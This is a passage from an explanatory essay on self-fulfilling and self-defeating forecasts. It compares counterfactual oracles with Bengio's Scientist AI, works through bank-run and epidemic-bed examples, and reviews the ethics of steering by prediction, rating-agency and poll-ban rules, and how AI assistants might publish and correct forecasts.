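The Scientist AI does best here, but only because someone told the scaffold to avoid runs and because the predictor correctly models how depositors will react. Suppose the predictor is wrong, and depositors ignore the forecast for a bank with a 70% baseline chance of a run. The newspaper would print 10% even though the chance is still 70%. With a counterfactual oracle, it would correctly print 70%.

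A counterfactual oracle needs little information about its audience because it only forecasts what happens when nobody reads the answer. The Scientist AI needs information about how people would react to each forecast it might publish. Heitzig's rule requires the baseline as well as the reactions, including reactions to ranges. With whole percentages, there are 101 single forecasts but 5,151 ranges, counting single figures as ranges. If the condition that ranges never provoke unusual reactions holds, the system does not have to learn the reaction to each one.

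The designs also leave different decisions to people. With a counterfactual oracle, the designers decide how often to hide an answer and what counts as nobody reading it. The system can't choose between correct forecasts, because an event has only one baseline. With the Scientist AI, the people who write and audit the scaffold's criteria choose between correct forecasts. Bengio and colleagues accept that people have to define the harm and that this is very difficult. A scaffold that protects the bank's depositors may not suit investors who have bet against the bank, but those investors can read the criteria and object.

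Heitzig suggests that his rule could replace such criteria, and it does prevent the system from favouring an outcome. Designers still have to choose between the smallest range and the even-handed one, and someone has to estimate the baseline. That estimate can make an enormous difference near 60%. Part of the decision also falls to readers. If the newspaper prints 10% to 90%, whether the bank survives depends on which part of the range its depositors take seriously.

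### Learning the effects of answers nobody has given

A newspaper that publishes a 50% forecast for a bank learns only what happens after that forecast, not what would have happened after 10% or 90%. Heitzig lists this as an open question for his design, because only the report a system actually makes can be compared with an outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues also describe answering such "what if" questions accurately as an open problem.

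More data of the same kind may not help. A scaffold that chose 10% for every bank of this kind would collect thousands of outcomes after forecasts of 10% and none after 60% or 90%. If the predictor was wrong that a forecast of 60% would lead to a run, nothing in the records would correct the error.

Holtman proposes a counterfactual oracle that never withholds its answer from users. The system works out the best answer for an imagined world in which people always see a blank screen, then shows that answer to real users. Because real users always see an answer, the system has no records of how people behave after seeing a blank screen. Holtman suggests using records from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since that answer told them nothing about this one.

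Withholding the forecast could work for a bank the newspaper seldom mentions. It would be less reliable for a bank whose forecast appears every morning, because depositors might take a missing forecast as a sign of trouble. The Scientist AI's withholding rule has the same problem, since it compares publication with silence.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's random hiding produces evidence about the baseline, as withholding forecasts does in an experiment to measure their influence. But the system learns only from the hidden cases, so if the newspaper hid one forecast in 50, it would need to cover 50,000 banks or other firms to get 1,000 scored outcomes. These outcomes would not show the effect of any forecast it printed.

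To predict the effects of a forecast that has never been published, a system has to generalise from other cases. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. They also want the predictor to learn causes that carry over from past events to future ones, such as why depositors panic. A predictor that had learned what caused past bank runs might make a good guess about how depositors would react to a new forecast. However, those runs mostly followed rumours, news reports and human judgments, and depositors may respond differently to an AI system's figure.

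## Deciding whether, when and how to publish

Before publishing a forecast, a publisher has to decide what the figure should mean. It could be a prediction of what will happen once people have read it, or of what would happen if nobody read it. The publisher could also choose the announcement that leads to the best result, and openly say so.

### Three numbers for one epidemic

Suppose a city's health agency uses an AI system to forecast how many intensive-care beds patients will need at the peak of an epidemic. The city has 520 beds. If the agency published nothing, patients would need 1,000. But people see fewer friends when a forecast frightens them, so if the agency published a forecast of p beds, patients would need 1,000 − 0.6p.

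| Aim | Published forecast | Beds needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State what will happen after publication | 625 | 625 | 105 too few beds |
| State what would happen without it | 1,000 | 400 | 120 spare beds |
| Avoid a shortage with the mildest warning | 800 | 520 | Exactly enough beds |

Publishing the only forecast that comes true leaves 105 patients without a bed. Publishing the baseline of 1,000 prevents the shortage, but the forecast looks 600 beds too high afterwards. Publishing 800 is best only for an agency that wants to avoid a shortage while disrupting people's lives as little as possible. An agency that worried more about lost wages might choose a lower figure.

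The figure of 800 is also false, whether people take it as the baseline or as the outcome. If the agency admits that it chose 800 to frighten people by the right amount, they may stop believing the figure and not react as the agency planned. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, argue that a "prediction" no longer works as one once everyone involved knows it is only a means to an outcome. An agency that wants to steer people openly would usually do better to publish the baseline and ask them to see fewer friends.

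It is easier for a publisher to steer events openly when any of several forecasts would come true if published, as in the example of the newspaper and the bank, because the publisher can explain its choice and still be right.

### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected the course of COVID-19 in Britain and the United States. One graph showed projected demand for critical-care beds far exceeding the number available, even with the milder measures then under discussion.

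*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways the model may have changed the epidemic. It may have changed the advice of SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, which had been offering ministers a choice of measures. Two days after first discussing the report, SAGE made a single recommendation, to close schools. The model also influenced policy, since the government changed its strategy as soon as the report came out and adopted almost all of the recommended measures within days. Finally, the projections may have led some people to stay at home voluntarily. This effect is the least certain, because people who cut their contacts before the rules changed may have been reacting to case numbers instead.

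Critics later called the projections too pessimistic because fewer people fell ill and died than in the main scenario. But that scenario assumed that the government would not adopt the stricter measures, so the lower numbers did not refute it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that the controversy may have contributed to the government's reluctance to order the short lockdown that SAGE called for that autumn, in which case a successful warning made a later one less effective.

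*Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) points out that the same defence can protect a bad model. If the city forecasts that it will need 1,000 beds and then needs only 400, the warning may have reduced the need by 600. But if the city would have needed only 700 beds without the warning, the forecast was badly wrong and the warning reduced the need by 300.

A fairer test is to compare events with the model's scenario for the measures the government adopted. This is still imperfect, because the scenarios in Report 9 did not allow for people's spontaneous reactions, and because people can follow the same rule in very different ways. For much of the pandemic, Germany let a household meet only one other person at a time. Someone could obey that rule by seeing the same friend every week or a different friend every night.

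### Whether forecasters may consider the effects

Van Basshuysen and colleagues think that people may praise a model afterwards for its good effects, but that scientists should never build, select or use one to produce those effects. They write that "there should be no wishful modelling". They fear that scientists who adjusted their figures to get a reaction would impose their own values and lose the public's trust.

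Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard went further in 2022, arguing that influence is never a legitimate purpose for a model. Restrictions do harm as well as good, and scientists who publish a worst case to win support for them have made a decision that the public should make. In the city, an agency that published 800 would have decided by itself that avoiding a shortage was worth the lost wages.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues themselves give an example that is hard to reconcile with the strict view. A doctor warns a patient that smoking and drinking may kill him and, as Ortmann notes, does so to change what the patient does. Van Basshuysen later argued in *Austinian Model Evaluation* (2023) that influence can sometimes be a model's purpose.

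Ortmann also argues that forecasters sometimes can't avoid steering. Many experts describe climate policy as a tragedy of the commons, in which each country gains by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If this description convinces governments that cooperation is hopeless and they keep polluting, it is partly self-fulfilling. Experts who notice this can keep using the model, say nothing or switch to another model, and each choice may affect what governments do. Ortmann concludes that because experts have to choose one of these options, at least one must be justifiable, even without the public's consent.

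This shows that experts can't avoid having an influence, but not that they are entitled to choose a model based on the influence it will have. They could pick the most accurate one and accept the consequences. Ortmann is more persuasive in arguing that steering is wrong mainly because forecasters hide it. Economists who design an auction for a government use models that change how people bid, but the government asked them to and the bidders can read the rules.

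King and Mertens worry that self-fulfilling predictions hide mistakes. They imagine two police captains who receive the same daily list of crime hotspots, which a software bug has made random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots, where they record more crime, so the list seems accurate. The other uses the list only to share out the hardest patrols fairly, without adding any. She finds no extra crime at the hotspots and starts looking for the error. Responsibility for the distorted figures is also hard to assign, because the data scientists can say they only made a prediction and the first captain can say she only relied on it.

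King and Mertens consider self-defeating predictions less dangerous because a visible failure prompts people to look for the cause. The epidemic is a partial counterexample. Critics could easily see that events differed from the projections, but they blamed a model that may have been right.

Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo gave a more technical answer in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2023). They study cases in which a decision about an individual affects that person's outcome, as Fybish and Susnjak explain. Their method trains one model to predict what would follow each possible decision, so that people with different goals can all use it to find the decision that suits them. In the city, the formula 1,000 − 0.6p serves as that model. Someone who wants an accurate forecast would use it to choose 625, and someone who wants the mildest warning that avoids a shortage would choose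 800.

This keeps the scientists' estimates separate from anyone's goals, which should answer much of Winsberg and Harvard's objection. It works well for a bank setting one customer's interest rate. It is harder to apply to a public forecast, because everyone in the city sees the same figure and someone still has to decide whose goal that figure should serve.

### Who has the authority to steer

Some people have a recognised right to influence events with predictions. When a wartime politician says "we will win", people understand that the aim is to raise morale. Central banks publish inflation forecasts partly to keep the public's expectations steady, which is part of their job. Newspapers and companies that run AI assistants have no such mandate.

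Donal Khosrowi proposed a useful test in 2023. A modeller's choices should stay the same if the modeller changes their mind about which outcome is desirable. A newspaper could apply this by asking whether it would print the same figure for a bank if the newspaper's owner stood to profit from the bank's collapse. Ortmann objects that putting accuracy first is itself a value judgement, and that ignoring foreseeable harm is not neutral.

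Both points can be right if the test applies only to the figure. The newspaper could then still consider the likely harm when deciding whether and when to publish the figure and what to print beside it. But withholding it is also risky, since depositors may take a missing forecast as a sign of trouble.

Writing about scientists in *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen would hold them responsible for the quality of their predictions and for any harm they could foresee. Universities, journals, the press and political institutions would share responsibility for how much power a prediction gains. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) say that predictive systems also create new responsibilities for developers, the organisations that use the systems, and regulators.

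### Rules already in use

EU Regulation 462/2013 requires rating agencies to announce each December the dates on which they will publish government ratings the following year. They have to publish on Fridays, after markets close, and can choose at most three dates a year for a government that did not ask to be rated. They may depart from the calendar if they explain why.

The rule is meant to prevent a rush to sell in the minutes after a downgrade, by giving investors and officials a weekend to read it. It also makes an agency's silence on other days less alarming. But it leaves in place any contract or regulation that forces investors to sell, it can delay useful news, and it gives speculators a date to prepare for. News of a downgrade can also leak before markets close. When S&P downgraded nine euro-area governments on a Friday evening in January 2012, reports of the decision had already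 reached traders that afternoon. Comparing market reactions on and off the calendar would be a poor test of the rule, because agencies are most likely to depart from the calendar in an emergency.

Under the same regulation, an agency has to tell a borrower about a new rating at least one full working day before publishing it. This lets the borrower point out factual errors before anyone acts on them. In August 2011, the US Treasury found a $2 trillion error in S&P's draft explanation for downgrading the United States. S&P corrected the figure but still downgraded the country that evening. Advance notice also gives the borrower time to lobby the agency and creates a risk of leaks.

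Many countries ban new polls just before an election, to keep late polls from changing people's votes or discouraging them from voting. Italy's ban lasts 15 days. France used to ban them for a week, but since 2002 has done so only on election day and the day before. Canada's Supreme Court struck down a three-day ban in 1998 as an unjustified limit on free expression.

The evidence supports a short ban better than a long one. Turnout was low among French overseas voters who already knew the mainland's exit polls, which is a good reason to keep near-certain results from people who are still voting. Ordinary polls are much less certain. The Swiss polls that slightly raised turnout came out 11 days before the vote, so a one-week ban would have come too late to stop them. A long ban also leaves parties with private polls that voters can't see, and stops pollsters from publishing real figures to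 counter a fake poll. If betting odds remain available, people may rely on those.

Another approach is to publish conditional forecasts, of the form "if this policy, then this result". They leave the choice of policy to someone else, and events under one policy can't refute a forecast about another. They work best when one person or institution controls the condition, as the doctor's patient does. Ortmann gives a harder case, in which an economist correctly says that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. Although the economist didn't say that a run would happen, repeated coverage of the forecast makes customers so nervous that 5% is now enough to start one.

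Conditional forecasts can also be too slow for an emergency, when officials may need to be told what to do. And people often forget the condition, as the critics of Report 9 did.

### An AI that answers millions of people

If a million people ask an AI assistant about the same bank, its private answers can affect the bank much as a front-page story would. The assistant's developer could start by stating whether each figure is the baseline or allows for people's reactions. Researchers have trained a small network to predict baselines for invented companies, but labelling an assistant's answers this way is only a proposal. The baseline becomes harder to know as more people use the assistant. De Unánue and Sobrino point out that once a model is in use, nobody can observe a world without it.

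A publisher could also print an estimate of its own influence beside the forecast. Researchers have measured the influence of search rankings and home-value estimates, so this is sometimes feasible. But it might do harm if the forecast is about a bank, because a depositor who reads that the publisher's past warnings made banks ten percentage points more likely to fail has a new reason to withdraw money. It may be safer to give the estimate to a regulator first.

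There is more evidence about how to express uncertainty, though it comes from forecasts that people made. Westwood and colleagues found that people who saw a candidate's chance of winning badly overestimated the candidate's share of the vote, which suggests that an assistant should also give the expected share. An assistant that quotes betting odds could also say how much money has been traded. Vincent, in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, warns that some local markets have only a few hundred dollars in trades, so one person can move the price. Vincent's advice is an untested starting point for newsroom policy.

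A publisher of true/false verdicts should find out whether anyone has bet on the wording. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground in Israel. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles did not count. Bettors who stood to lose wanted Fabian to say that Israel had intercepted the missile. Fabian received death threats, and someone circulated forged emails agreeing to a correction in Fabian's name. If a market used an AI fact-checker's verdict to settle bets, bettors would have the same reason to feed the fact-checker forged evidence.

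When a verdict is wrong, the publisher should correct it where people first saw it. Community Notes, the closest test of this, cut reposts by roughly half after a note appeared, but most reposts had already happened by then. Those notes mainly corrected other people's posts, so using this method for an AI system's own mistakes is still a proposal. Unlike a newspaper, an AI company may have a record of who received the wrong answer and could notify each of them. If the verdict was about a bank, the company would also need to publish the correction, so that depositors know others have seen it. It should keep the original forecast on record and avoid calling a warning wrong just because people acted on it.

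People would be safer if they did not all rely on one source. Van Basshuysen gives the example of a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to shrinking economies. Governments used it to justify spending cuts. In 2013, the graduate student Thomas Herndon and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other serious flaws in the paper. By then, several other studies had supported the original result and probably added to its influence. Van Basshuysen proposes including more varied experts and methods. Consulting several AI systems would help only if they tended to make different mistakes.

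Sometimes the best protection against a verdict's effects comes from someone other than the publisher. Merton noted in 1948 that bank failures had become rare in the United States after the government introduced deposit insurance. An insured depositor has little reason to join a run, whatever an AI system's verdict on the bank. An assistant asked whether a bank is safe could therefore also explain how much of the person's money is insured.
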